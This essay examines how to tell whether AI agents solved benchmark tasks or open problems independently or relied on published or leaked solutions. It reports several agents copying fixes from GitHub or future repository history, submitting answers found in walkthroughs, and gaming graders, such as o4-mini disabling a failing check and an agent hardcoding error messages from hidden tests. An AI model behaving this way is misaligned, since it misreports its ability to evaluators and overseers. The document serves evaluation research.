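# Did the AI agent solve it? Checking claimed solves when solutions are already public

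## What it means to solve a task independently

When an AI system gives the right answer to a puzzle, a benchmark task or an open problem in mathematics, it may have worked the answer out, remembered it from training, or found it somewhere during the attempt. People who test AI systems increasingly have to tell these apart, because many of the tasks have solutions on the public web and the systems can now search it.

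Most of these systems are *agents*, language models that act in steps by using tools such as a web search, a code shell or a file editor. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives the agent its task, tools, limits and environment. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent tests the model and harness together. The same model may therefore score differently with and without an internet connection. The harness usually also keeps the *transcript*, the full record of a run, which includes the reasoning the model showed, its tool calls, what the tools returned and the final output.

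A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some benchmarks score against an *answer key*, a set of reference answers. Others run a check. In SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, the agent gets a real bug from an open-source project, and its repair passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. Either way, the scoring program normally evaluates only the end product, so an agent that diagnosed the bug and an agent that downloaded the project's own repair both pass. As Luo and Peng (2026) put it in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, a correct answer can conceal why an agent succeeded.

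### Correct, independent, new

Announcements of AI results often conflate whether the result is correct, whether the agent reached it independently, and whether it is new. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, an OpenAI vice-president wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The person who runs the website that lists the problems replied that the model had found existing papers he did not know about. The solutions were correct, but they were not new, and GPT-5 had not derived them.

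A larger exercise on the same list shows how much the three can differ. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, on 700 problems that the site marked as open. Human graders found 63 of its responses technically correct, but 50 of those solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Of the other 13, five pointed to a solution in the existing literature. Three were arguments that Aletheia seems to have produced itself for problems that someone else had already solved. This is *rediscovery*, reaching a solution that already existed in the literature, without evidence of having copied it. The remaining five, three of which settled only part of a problem, were new as far as the team could establish.

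Correctness, novelty and independence each need different evidence. Checking the proof establishes whether it is correct, and a proof-checking program can do much of that work. Establishing novelty requires a literature search, which Feng and colleagues found the longest and most arduous step of their project. Judging independence requires the agent's transcript, which can show whether the agent looked up a solution but not whether it learned one in training. The team read Aletheia's logs and concluded that it had not taken the three rediscovered solutions directly from the literature, but they acknowledged that it might have absorbed them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Even a novel result may not be independent, because someone may have given the agent an unpublished draft.

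### Authorised information

An *independent solve* is a correct result that the agent reached from authorised information, without relying on a published solution to that task. *Authorised information* is what the agent is meant to know or be able to look up under the task's rules. A *published solution* is any public text, code or data that contains the answer or a full method for reaching it. This includes a *reconstruction* by someone other than the task's maker, such as a competitor's walkthrough, a recovered cipher key or a reimplementation of missing code, which may be as complete as the original.

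Under this definition, whether an agent solved a task independently depends on the task's rules. An agent that consults a programming manual can still solve a coding task independently, but doing so in a closed-book test would disqualify it. Task makers therefore need a principle for deciding what help to allow.

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats information as out of bounds when it goes beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates. This standard is fairly clear for bug repair, because a programmer can read the project's history up to today but not the repair that a colleague will write next month. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line in an audit of coding agents. It lets the agent inspect the version of the code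 it receives and everything that came before, but counts later versions as off limits, whether the agent gets them from the web or from traces left on its own machine.

Security tests need a more precise rule about what agents may look up. In CVE-Bench, the agent must attack a server through a specific, publicly catalogued vulnerability. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* includes the centre's earlier rule for its agents, which limited them to the material provided and forbade looking up further details of the vulnerability. But human researchers often download the source code of the software they are testing. The revised rule allows this but still forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attack code.

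According to CAISI's *Background*, the evaluator's intent is what matters for the measurement, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule. An agent can obey every instruction and still spoil the test through ordinary searching, caching or reading of files, as Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*. But people forget to write their intent down. CAISI found no clear preferred setting for internet access in the documentation of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. By reading other evaluators' transcripts, it discovered that they had been running the benchmark without internet access while it had been running it with access, so the two sides were in effect giving different tests.

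Authorised information includes most of what the model learned in training. Testers cannot order a model not to know things, and the test should bring out most of that knowledge. The exception is the solution to the task itself. *Recall* means reproducing a solution learned in training instead of working it out. It does not count as an independent solve, even if the agent did nothing dishonest to obtain the solution.

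### Exposure and dependence

*Contamination* is the presence of a task's solution in the training data (training-time contamination) or within the agent's reach during the run (run-time contamination). *Exposure* means that the agent encountered a published solution, whether or not it used it. *Dependence* means that the published solution caused the agent's success. People easily go from claiming one to claiming the next, and evidence for contamination is usually much easier to get than evidence for dependence.

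HackDetect, Shao and colleagues' method for auditing finished runs, requires the auditor to show that the benchmark made a shortcut available, that the agent used it, and that the score therefore overstates the ability being tested. If the agent opened a hidden file but nothing from it reached the submission, the score stands. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses a rubric to find faults in the task, so it can flag a leaked answer even if the model ignored it. The rubric grades access separately from whether that access was enough to pass. This is compatible with HackDetect's rule, because a leak is a fault in the task even if this particular agent didn't use it.

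A tester can check whether an agent relied on a published solution by doing a *sealed run*, in which the known routes to that solution are closed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes rerunning eleven problems with the leaks removed, and the model still got eight right. It could evidently solve those eight without help, but it may still have copied the solutions the first time. The three failures do not prove that it had relied on the published solutions, because an agent's results vary from run to run.

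How much it matters how an agent reached its solution depends on the claim. People mostly read a benchmark score as a measure of ability, and success in the sealed run is enough for that. The claim that an agent solved a particular famous problem is about one run, so it matters how the agent reached the solution in that run.

### Five hard cases

If an agent finishes its own solution and then reads a published one, the solve is still independent if the transcript contains the finished answer before the reading and the agent submits that answer unchanged. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a paper on how agents use stored notes, illustrates why the order matters. At step 6 an agent reads a note that recommends a delay between repeated network requests, and at step 7 it adds the delay. Whether the note changed what the agent did depends on what the agent had written at step 4. A plan that first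 appears at step 6 or later cannot show that the agent was already going to add the delay. Even if an agent submits its answer unchanged, reading the published solution may have helped it, if only by assuring it that it could stop revising.

An agent that reads a solution and then derives the result correctly in its own steps has shown that it can follow the argument and perhaps fill its gaps, but not that it can solve the task independently. The agent learned from the solution which route works, and we can't tell from the transcript whether it would have succeeded without that knowledge. Finding out takes a fresh run without the solution, and any claim of an independent solve should rest on that run.

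An agent can recall a general technique and still solve a task independently. Mathematicians and programmers all use methods they learned from others, so a standard that forbade this would leave nothing to count. Aletheia's solution to problem 1051 on the Erdős list seems to use a classical idea, moving to the tail of a series and applying a known test called Mahler's criterion, and Feng and colleagues still classed it as autonomous. Recall becomes a problem when it is specific to the task. Ludwig and colleagues do not penalise an agent for reasoning about what a project's developers might have written, but they do count it as a shortcut when the agent writes out the developers' code from training memory. In a case from Shao and colleagues, the agent clearly did not solve the task independently. It was asked to find a good sorting network, a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps that puts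 any input of a given length in order. It produced a publicly documented optimal network of 60 comparators, and its transcript contained no independent search for one. A useful test is how much of the intended work remains once the agent has the technique. If only substitution remains, the technique was a full method, and so a published solution.

The same consideration applies to near-duplicate tasks. Erdős problem 397, for which Aletheia found a simple counterexample, is a variant of a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A solution to the olympiad question is for practical purposes a solution to the Erdős problem, so an agent that found or remembered it would not have solved the problem independently, even if its source didn't mention Erdős. Feng and colleagues count this case as a rediscovery based on the logs, with their usual reservation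 about training. If two tasks share only a setting and the agent still has to find the step that differs, the earlier task is more like a lesson in technique.

Sometimes an agent learns only that a solution exists. On a benchmark, it can reasonably assume this anyway, since Anthropic advises test-makers to prepare a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable. On an open problem, the information is more useful. The agent knows that the problem can be solved if it keeps trying, and if it also knows which way the answer went, it doesn't have to choose between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample. The solve can still be independent, but whoever reports it ought to report the hint. Some hints reveal more than the existence or direction of a solution. Shao and colleagues count it as an exposure when a benchmark's own settings reveal something the agent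 had to infer, such as the true number of clusters in a dataset.

Learning that a task has already been solved can also change what the agent does next. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 post by Jain from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a small data-processing program. The agent's copy of the program already included the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the issue, which pushed it towards searching for the fix.

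### The objection that engineers look things up

That agent did what many engineers would do. Programmers who meet a bug in someone else's library check whether a fix exists, and few employers would want them to spend two days deriving one they could have found with a single search. So a benchmark that penalizes retrieval seems to penalize good practice. Often, nobody has told the agents not to retrieve solutions either. In the study by Ludwig and colleagues, the standard instructions neither allowed nor restricted fetching outside solutions. With network access, three open-weight models attempted some kind of shortcut in 60.7 to 90.1 per cent of their runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. When the researchers added an instruction to construct solutions independently, the figure fell to between 9.8 and 14.2 per cent. Because the agents mostly stopped when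 asked, they seem more like workers following ordinary habits than like cheats.

The objection is sound for tasks in which lookup is part of the job. BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find and easy to check, measures searching, so blocking web access would make no sense. Jain accepts that broad access may also suit a coding test if the test measures how well an agent uses the surroundings of a real codebase.

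Other scores are meant to measure derivation. People use them to judge whether an agent could repair a bug that nobody has repaired yet. Testers use old bugs as substitutes because they already know what a good repair looks like, but a new bug has no fix to download. CAISI's criterion applies here: a programmer in the real setting could not look ahead at someone else's solution to the same problem. A score that includes such lookups is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would do in that setting. It also distorts comparisons, since it puts a model that keeps to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage against one that does not.

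An agent can use tools and still solve a task independently. In its own tests, CAISI saw agents use the internet to install software, read documentation and "cheat sheets", and query a database of factorised numbers for cryptography puzzles, all of which it considered legitimate. It decided to run coding tests offline and to limit agents in security tests to package installation and a list of approved sites. But it warns that rules which block legitimate strategies will understate what a model can do in practice. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, leaves the internet open but scores any run in which the agent found the solution there as zero. Agents can therefore use a search engine, but not every page it returns. I expect more benchmarks to need that distinction, since testing agents without search is becoming unrealistic.

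### Grader gaming

Contamination differs from *grader gaming*, which means exploiting how the scoring works to get a passing score without a real solution. In CAISI's 2025 overview of the subject, Hamin and Edelman classify both as evaluation cheating, but terms vary. Terminal-Bench's team uses "reward hacking" for an agent's shortcuts, including downloading solutions, and reserves "cheating" for people who alter the benchmark or give their agent information about specific tasks.

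CAISI's review of its own transcripts found a clear example of both problems. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles whose answers are secret strings, GPT-5 found a walkthrough for one puzzle online and submitted the string it contained. This was contamination, although the answer was correct. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check inside the program fail when certain keys and values overlapped. It disabled the check. The tests passed but the overlap remained, so this was grader gaming, and the result was wrong regardless of where it came from.

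More thorough tests can catch grader gaming, because the code doesn't solve the task, but they will not catch a copied repair, which works as well as the original. Some runs combine gaming and copying. Jain describes an agent that obtained hidden test files and hardcoded the error message the tests checked for.

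## How published solutions reach an agent

A model can memorize a published solution before the run, come across it in a search during the run, or receive it with the task. Only some of these routes leave a trace in the transcript, and writing a new task doesn't close all of them.

### Training data

Developers train models on text and code from the web, which may include the repair to a bug, a forum thread that answers an exam question, or a copy of a benchmark's answer key. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) reported signs that models had seen many of SWE-bench Verified's tasks in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from the data company Scale AI. But SWE-bench Pro also consists of public repairs,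 and Dan, Da and colleagues acknowledge in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) that these repairs are older than the models they tested.

A model can also memorise outcomes without having seen an answer key. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks that included betting on cricket. The agents won 61.8 per cent of their bets, compared with the 57.5 per cent expected if the market was well calibrated, so the model may have memorised some of the results.

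Benchmark designers miss this route because they can't inspect the training data. Many add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets model developers find the benchmark in their data and remove it. This works only if every copy carries the string, and *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports copies of two well-known benchmarks with the string removed. Transcripts don't show whether a model recalled a solution, so detecting recall takes indirect tests of what the model remembers.

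This route does not affect a newly written task until someone trains a model on data collected after the task was published. The task has to be new in substance, so a reworded olympiad question would not qualify.

### Web search during the run

Han and colleagues came across those copies while studying agents that search the web. An agent looking for background on a question may find a page that contains the question and its answer. They tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects; SimpleQA, 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They counted a question as exposed if the agent retrieved a page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and the page's address contained the benchmark's name.

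In the study, agents found the labelled dataset for about 3 per cent of questions. The rate was about 3.4 per cent on HLE, 1.0 to 1.2 per cent on SimpleQA and 1.9 to 4.2 per cent on GPQA. In one HLE run, the agent worked out an answer, saw a different one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's answer, which is direct evidence that it relied on the dataset.

The HLE and GPQA benchmarks require users to request access on Hugging Face, but people with access uploaded open copies, and the agents found those. A designer who checks only the official page will miss these copies.

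When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the exposed questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15 per cent. Even if the drop was 15 percentage points, the site added only about half a point to the overall HLE score, because few questions were exposed. But Hugging Face was probably not the only source. The agents also did worse on HLE and SimpleQA when the team limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, which suggests that later copies and discussions elsewhere had helped. The date filter could miss pages without a recorded date.

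The 3 per cent figure also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

### Three levels of leakage

A web address does not show whether the agent saw the answer, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of leakage and use a different method to detect each (*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, 2026).

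At the weakest level, *benchmark metadata leakage*, the search results include pages associated with the benchmark, whether or not the agent opens them. The detector compares the pages' addresses with a list of patterns. The list includes all of GitHub, the main host of open-source code, and words such as "quiz", "question" and "test", so a harmless page about blood tests might match.

*Question-context leakage* occurs when a page contains the question's wording or its specific source, such as the article the question is based on, but not the correct answer. To detect it, the team measures the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, as a fraction of the question's length.

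In *explicit answer leakage*, a page gives both the question and the correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checks for this, with instructions to count a page only if it reproduces long passages of the question word for word and attaches the answer to them. A similar case with a patient of a different age does not count.

The team checked the answer detector against human judgement. On the first 160 questions of Medbullets, a set of medical practice questions, its precision was 100 per cent, so every leak it reported was real. Its recall was 83.3 per cent, so it missed one real leak in six. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, its precision was about 94.9 per cent, but people reviewed only the leaks it reported, so nobody knows how many it missed. These figures rest on few cases, since the detector reported only 39 steps with a leaked answer on MedQA and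 ten on all of Medbullets. Its strict rules also don't count a paraphrased question that appears with its answer, which could help an agent just as much.

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiment with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba whose full transcripts they could read. They used six medical benchmarks, some of them subsets of larger ones. The table shows how many questions the agent retrieved an explicit answer for, and its accuracy on questions with and without a benchmark-related search result.

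| Benchmark | Questions | Answer retrieved | Accuracy without a benchmark-related result | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 20.8% | 29.2% |
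| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 74.4% | 80.0% |

Finding the leaked answer usually helped the agent. On MedXpertQA, a hard ten-choice exam, it got 73.9 per cent of questions right when it found the answer, compared with 40.6 per cent overall. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, its working answer was correct 19 per cent of the time at the step when the leaked answer appeared and 79 per cent one step later. That jump is somewhat exaggerated, because the team counted a step with no working answer as wrong. Some websites list the options in a different order, which at first misled the agent even when it had found the answer.

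Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores on the HLE questions by up to 4 per cent. The figure matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8 per cent) and its accuracy on the 77 with no benchmark-related result (20.8 per cent). But the agent retrieved the answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most two points to its score. The rest must come from weaker leaks or from differences between the two groups of questions. The same subtraction on MedQA would imply that leakage lowered the score by 1.5 points.

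### Why exposed questions can show lower accuracy

The comparison works only if exposed and unexposed questions are equally hard, as Wang and colleagues assume, but the exposed ones are probably harder. An agent that knows the answer stops early, while an agent that is stuck keeps searching, and each extra search is another chance to hit a benchmark page. The team's step-by-step analysis fits this explanation. On five of the six benchmarks, runs that had already turned up a benchmark-related result were less likely to reach the right answer at the next step than runs that had not, although the difference on Medbullets could be due to chance.

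Suppose an agent gets 90 per cent of easy questions and 40 per cent of hard ones right, and leaks raise its score on the hard ones to 70 per cent. If only the hard questions are exposed, the agent scores 70 per cent on the exposed group and 90 per cent on the unexposed group, so the leak looks harmful even though it added 30 points. Leaks can also look helpful when they have no effect. Famous questions may be both easier and more widely copied, so the agent could do better on the exposed group even if it ignored every leak.

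Han and colleagues found that accuracy on GPQA was slightly lower for exposed questions than for the others. But when they reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked, Perplexity's deep research agent did worse. A test for dependence on published solutions should likewise compare results on the same questions with and without access, because this removes the difference in difficulty between exposed and unexposed questions.

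Frequent exposure to published answers can also make little difference to a score. Wang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99 per cent with web search and 97 per cent without.

### Whether new tasks escape web search

A recent release date is weak protection against leaks. MedXpertQA and the HLE subset date from 2025, but agents found leaks in research papers, data repositories and forums. Medbullets became a benchmark in 2025, but its questions had appeared on Twitter between April 2022 and December 2023.

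A restricted search engine can still leak answers if the benchmark comes from the material it searches. Valyu, an agent that draws on curated sources, leaked no answers on 100 MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues then tried it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of medical papers that Valyu can search. They report the leakage rate as 78 per cent in one place and as 65 out of 100 questions in another. A new question is safe from web search only while both the question and its source remain unpublished.

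Benchmarks of old software bugs can't meet that condition, because the projects published the fixes before anyone made the tasks. This is one reason Cursor prefers tests built from private code. Dan and colleagues saw a frontier model copy reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that fetched a project's copy of the exact test file its task called for.

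Testers may leave web search on without deciding to. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with its default settings, which include web search. The agent had to repair a flaw in a file-compression package. Its first four actions after reading the description were web fetches, and the fourth retrieved the project's own repair.

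### Later versions of a code repository

An agent may be able to find the repair without using the web, in the code repository it is given. A repository stores the project's past versions along with its current files. To make a bug-repair task, a designer sets the files back to the version before the repair. If the stored history still includes later versions, the agent can read the repair there.

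Users reported this problem in SWE-bench in 2025. According to Dan and colleagues, it later appeared in SWE-bench Pro too, with reports in 2025 and 2026. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the official SWE-bench environments had not properly deleted the fixes. Its team also found that a model trained in uncorrected environments tended to earn rewards by looking at future versions, so training with such leaks can teach a model to look for them.

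SWE-bench Pro had a similar fault. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, a nonprofit unrelated to CAISI), explains that the original setup reverted the files but left the full history in place. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own copy, but warned that the official version might remain unpatched. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used leaked solutions through stored history or web search. Le and colleagues found full, uncleaned histories in six of the 13 software repair benchmarks and datasets they surveyed.

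Designers overlook the leak because the files look right and a stored history is a normal part of a project that developers use all the time. In another of Le and colleagues' cases, the bug report described an old fault that had returned. The agent searched the history for the earlier repair, found the change it needed and applied it. Le and colleagues count this as leakage, but a developer would have done the same. If the earlier repair predates the bug, as their account suggests, it would be authorised information under the rule that Ludwig and colleagues use.

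Even when a bug has no later fix to leak, a new task built on an existing project can expose its solution. In SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks, the designers introduced the bug without saving the change to the project's history, so the history still held the working code. An agent could recover that code by comparing the current files with the history.

### Hidden tests, feedback and error messages

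SWE-smith was one of 147 training environments that Zarov and colleagues used for Avalon-M1, a system in which several copies of a model work together as an organisation. Each environment is a set of tasks, with tools for doing them and a program that scores the results. Every one to three days during training, the team audited 10,000 to 100,000 runs. They searched the transcripts for signs of leaks, looked for suspicious clusters of identical scores, and reconstructed the best submissions to see what they did. They confirmed each finding in the raw logs.

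The most common fault, found in 60 of the 147 environments, was that the environment returned part of the reference answer to the agent. The answer usually leaked through feedback on a submission, data attached to a tool's output, or error messages meant to help the agent try again. For instance, SWE-rebench V2 returned the name and result of every hidden test after each failed submission. The team changed it to report only correctness, scores and counts.

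The 60 cases vary in severity and include complete reference answers, scoring rubrics and test names. The audit does not establish how often agents used what they saw. Agents can exploit even a fragment of an answer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* confirms a case on Terminal-Bench in which an agent tuned its output to the leaked beginning of an answer.

In 14 environments, some of which may be among the 60, the agent could recover a solution from files, stored history or outside sources, or could change files that the scoring program relied on. Several environments kept the hidden tests where the agent could find them. The team now copies the tests in only when the agent submits and deletes them afterwards. In one set of 2,698 coding tasks, 519 still had the finished implementation on another branch, a parallel version of the project in the same repository.

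The team first noticed many of these faults in the agents' behaviour, not by reading the environment's code. A code reviewer checks whether the score is right and may not check what else the program prints. Writing new questions doesn't help, since a faulty scoring program leaks their answers too.

When one route was closed, agents often used another. After Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from the OpenSWE coding tasks, agents fetched the project's code or the fix from GitHub in 24 of the 66 runs in one audit. Those runs scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

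In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found a similar split in environments from which it had already removed later versions. Agents searched the repository's history in 21 per cent of runs, and those runs succeeded slightly less often than average (56.6 against 60.0 per cent). Agents retrieved a solution in only 4.3 per cent of runs, but 72.3 per cent of those runs succeeded. Agents probably search a cleaned history when they are struggling, so these rates have the same weakness as the comparison of exposed and unexposed questions.

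### Answers in the harness or prompt

Sometimes the tester gives the agent the solution by mistake. Le and colleagues describe an early version of their harness that gave the agent full access to its machine, to avoid permission errors when it built software. The prompt told the agent to consult a folder for build instructions and other details. The designers had put everything about a task in that folder, which made scoring convenient, but this included a configuration file with the name and location of the official repair. The agent read the file while working on a bug in the programming language PHP, and its changes matched the official repair exactly. Le and colleagues now give the agent a separate folder with only the material it may see.

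Task instructions can leak a solution too. Dan and colleagues repaired 18 SWE-bench Pro tasks and discarded four because the instructions gave away details of the solution or the tests. Some described the reference fix file by file. One specified which error handling to change and in which function. Its corrected version describes only how the program should behave when decryption fails.

These leaks are hard to avoid because instructions must also be complete enough to be fair. In 119 other tasks, Dan and colleagues had to repair instructions that omitted something the tests required. A writer who fills such gaps while looking at the reference repair can easily start describing how to fix the program instead of what it should do. Reviewers also find this distinction difficult. Engineers rejected 26 automated warnings of solution leakage, more than for any other type of fault. Writing new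 tasks doesn't reduce this risk, because the leak comes from whoever writes the instructions.

A prompt can also raise scores a great deal without containing the solution. Le and colleagues gave an agent 62 security bugs in Go programs, with and without source code that triggered the fault. The code showed which function failed and how the program called it. When the agent had this code, the share of repairs that stopped the known fault rose from 69.4 to 95.2 per cent, but the share that passed the original developers' tests rose only from 41.9 to 48.4 per cent. A real bug report might well include such code, so it can be authorised information, but scores with and without it are not comparable. Le and colleagues recommend reporting both scores.

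## Telling recall from reasoning

The hardest possibility to rule out is that the model learned the solution in training, because recall leaves no tool call in the transcript and outsiders rarely see the training data. The model may also give plausible reasoning for a recalled fix. Blocking web access during the run doesn't help, because it doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Testers therefore look for indirect signs, such as correct answers that the model couldn't have worked out from the information it was given, or scores that fall when the task is disguised or new.

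### Removing the tools or the inputs

If an agent can still answer a question after the tester has removed whatever it needs to find the answer, it must have known or guessed the answer. On a web research benchmark, the tester can switch off search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applied this closed-book test to six models on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts. Each model had four attempts at each question and got credit if any was right. Without searching, the models answered between 20.4 and 44.5 per cent of the questions correctly.

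A model's final score does not show how much it relied on search. At one extreme, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 per cent without tools and gained 28.5 points from searching. At the other, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 per cent without tools and gained 49.4 points. Their final scores were only about three points apart.

A correct closed-book answer does not prove that the model memorised the benchmark. BrowseComp questions combine old facts about subjects such as schools and films, which a model may have learned from ordinary pages. The paper calls this *intrinsic knowledge dependence* and distinguishes it from contamination, but a question answered this way still doesn't test searching.

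The paper also tested agents that could search a fixed document collection from which everything supporting the right answer had been removed. Their average success was 6.2 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for the same models without search. In ordinary runs on this collection, more than half of the agents' queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved page. The paper concludes that agents mostly use search to confirm guesses, and that they drop good guesses when they find no confirmation. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, however. The closed-book instructions were to commit to a best guess, while the default search instructions were to do rigorous, cross-checked research.

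For coding tasks, the tester can withhold the code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models only a task's identifier and a few pieces of the bug report, then revealed more of the report round by round. Human experts looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet supplied. For every model tested, they found signs of recall on more than 65 per cent of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, and on more than 18 per cent the model recovered lines of the actual repair or details of the tests.

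The 18 per cent figure is the stronger evidence because the larger figure includes cases where the model named only the affected file or the general logic of the fix. A programmer who knows the project well could often guess those from a partial bug report. Running the same procedure on bugs newer than the models would show how often such guesses succeed.

### Prompting for the reference solution

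A tester can also ask the model outright for the published solution. OpenAI did this before announcing, in February 2026, that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the reference repair and could change its approach over 15 turns. One judge model graded how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

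All three models reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a bug in how Django, a web framework, handles usernames, from a fragment of the bug report. The fix included a password check that the fragment did not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in a fix to an astronomy library and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a bug report and its fix, including line numbers, from only the task's identifier.

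Nobody can derive the wording of a stranger's comment from a bug report, so a match like Claude's is very strong evidence of exposure. A match on a one-line repair is weaker evidence, because there may be only one sensible way to write it. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) add in *BenchChecker* that the test can miss recall, because a model may remember the logic of a repair and write it differently. And a model that can recite a repair when prompted might still have worked it out in the scored run. OpenAI's examples show that the three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not report how many.

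OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was faulty tests. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. These faults make recall more useful, since a model that remembers the original repair can meet the tests' requirements, while one that reasons well from the report may fail. OpenAI became suspicious of its models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

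The same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended instead, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

### Knowledge the task did not supply

Sometimes a model's reasoning shows recall without any prompting. In one of the 31 tasks, the tests required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a guess that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI traces this to Django's release notes. Release notes are ordinary documentation, and a model may recall them without having seen the repair. But these notes describe a later version than the agent's copy of the code, so they contain information that a programmer at the time could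 not have had.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a competition in abstract reasoning, noticed something similar in its own tests. In each of its ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Models receive the grids as numbers, while people usually see each number as a fixed colour. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while reasoning about a puzzle. Those are the correct colours, but nothing the model received from the harness referred to the colours or to ARC-AGI.

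The model had evidently learned a good deal about ARC-AGI in training. But this doesn't show that it remembered the answer to this puzzle, because ARC Prize scores models on unpublished tasks. Chollet and colleagues worry instead that if the public and private puzzles are similar enough, a model trained heavily on the public ones may do better on the private ones than expected from its general reasoning. They think this is happening but don't know how much it raises scores or whether developers intended it.

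### Disguising the task

A model that has memorised an answer may fail when the tester changes the details of a problem but keeps the reasoning the same. For example, the tester can change the numbers in a mathematics problem. A model that still gives the original answer is almost certainly recalling it. Software tasks are harder to change this way because the program has to keep working.

Chen and colleagues disguised the tasks in four ways. They reworded the bug report, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. For the reordered and rewritten versions, they confirmed that the working parts still passed their tests and that the bug was still there. They made three disguised versions of each task and averaged the results.

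| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The team tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop is not comparable with the others. Renaming caused most of the drop, lowering the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own. Rewording the bug report lowered one of those models' scores by two points and did not lower the other two. Benchmark designers who only paraphrase old questions may therefore leave most of the advantage of familiarity in place.

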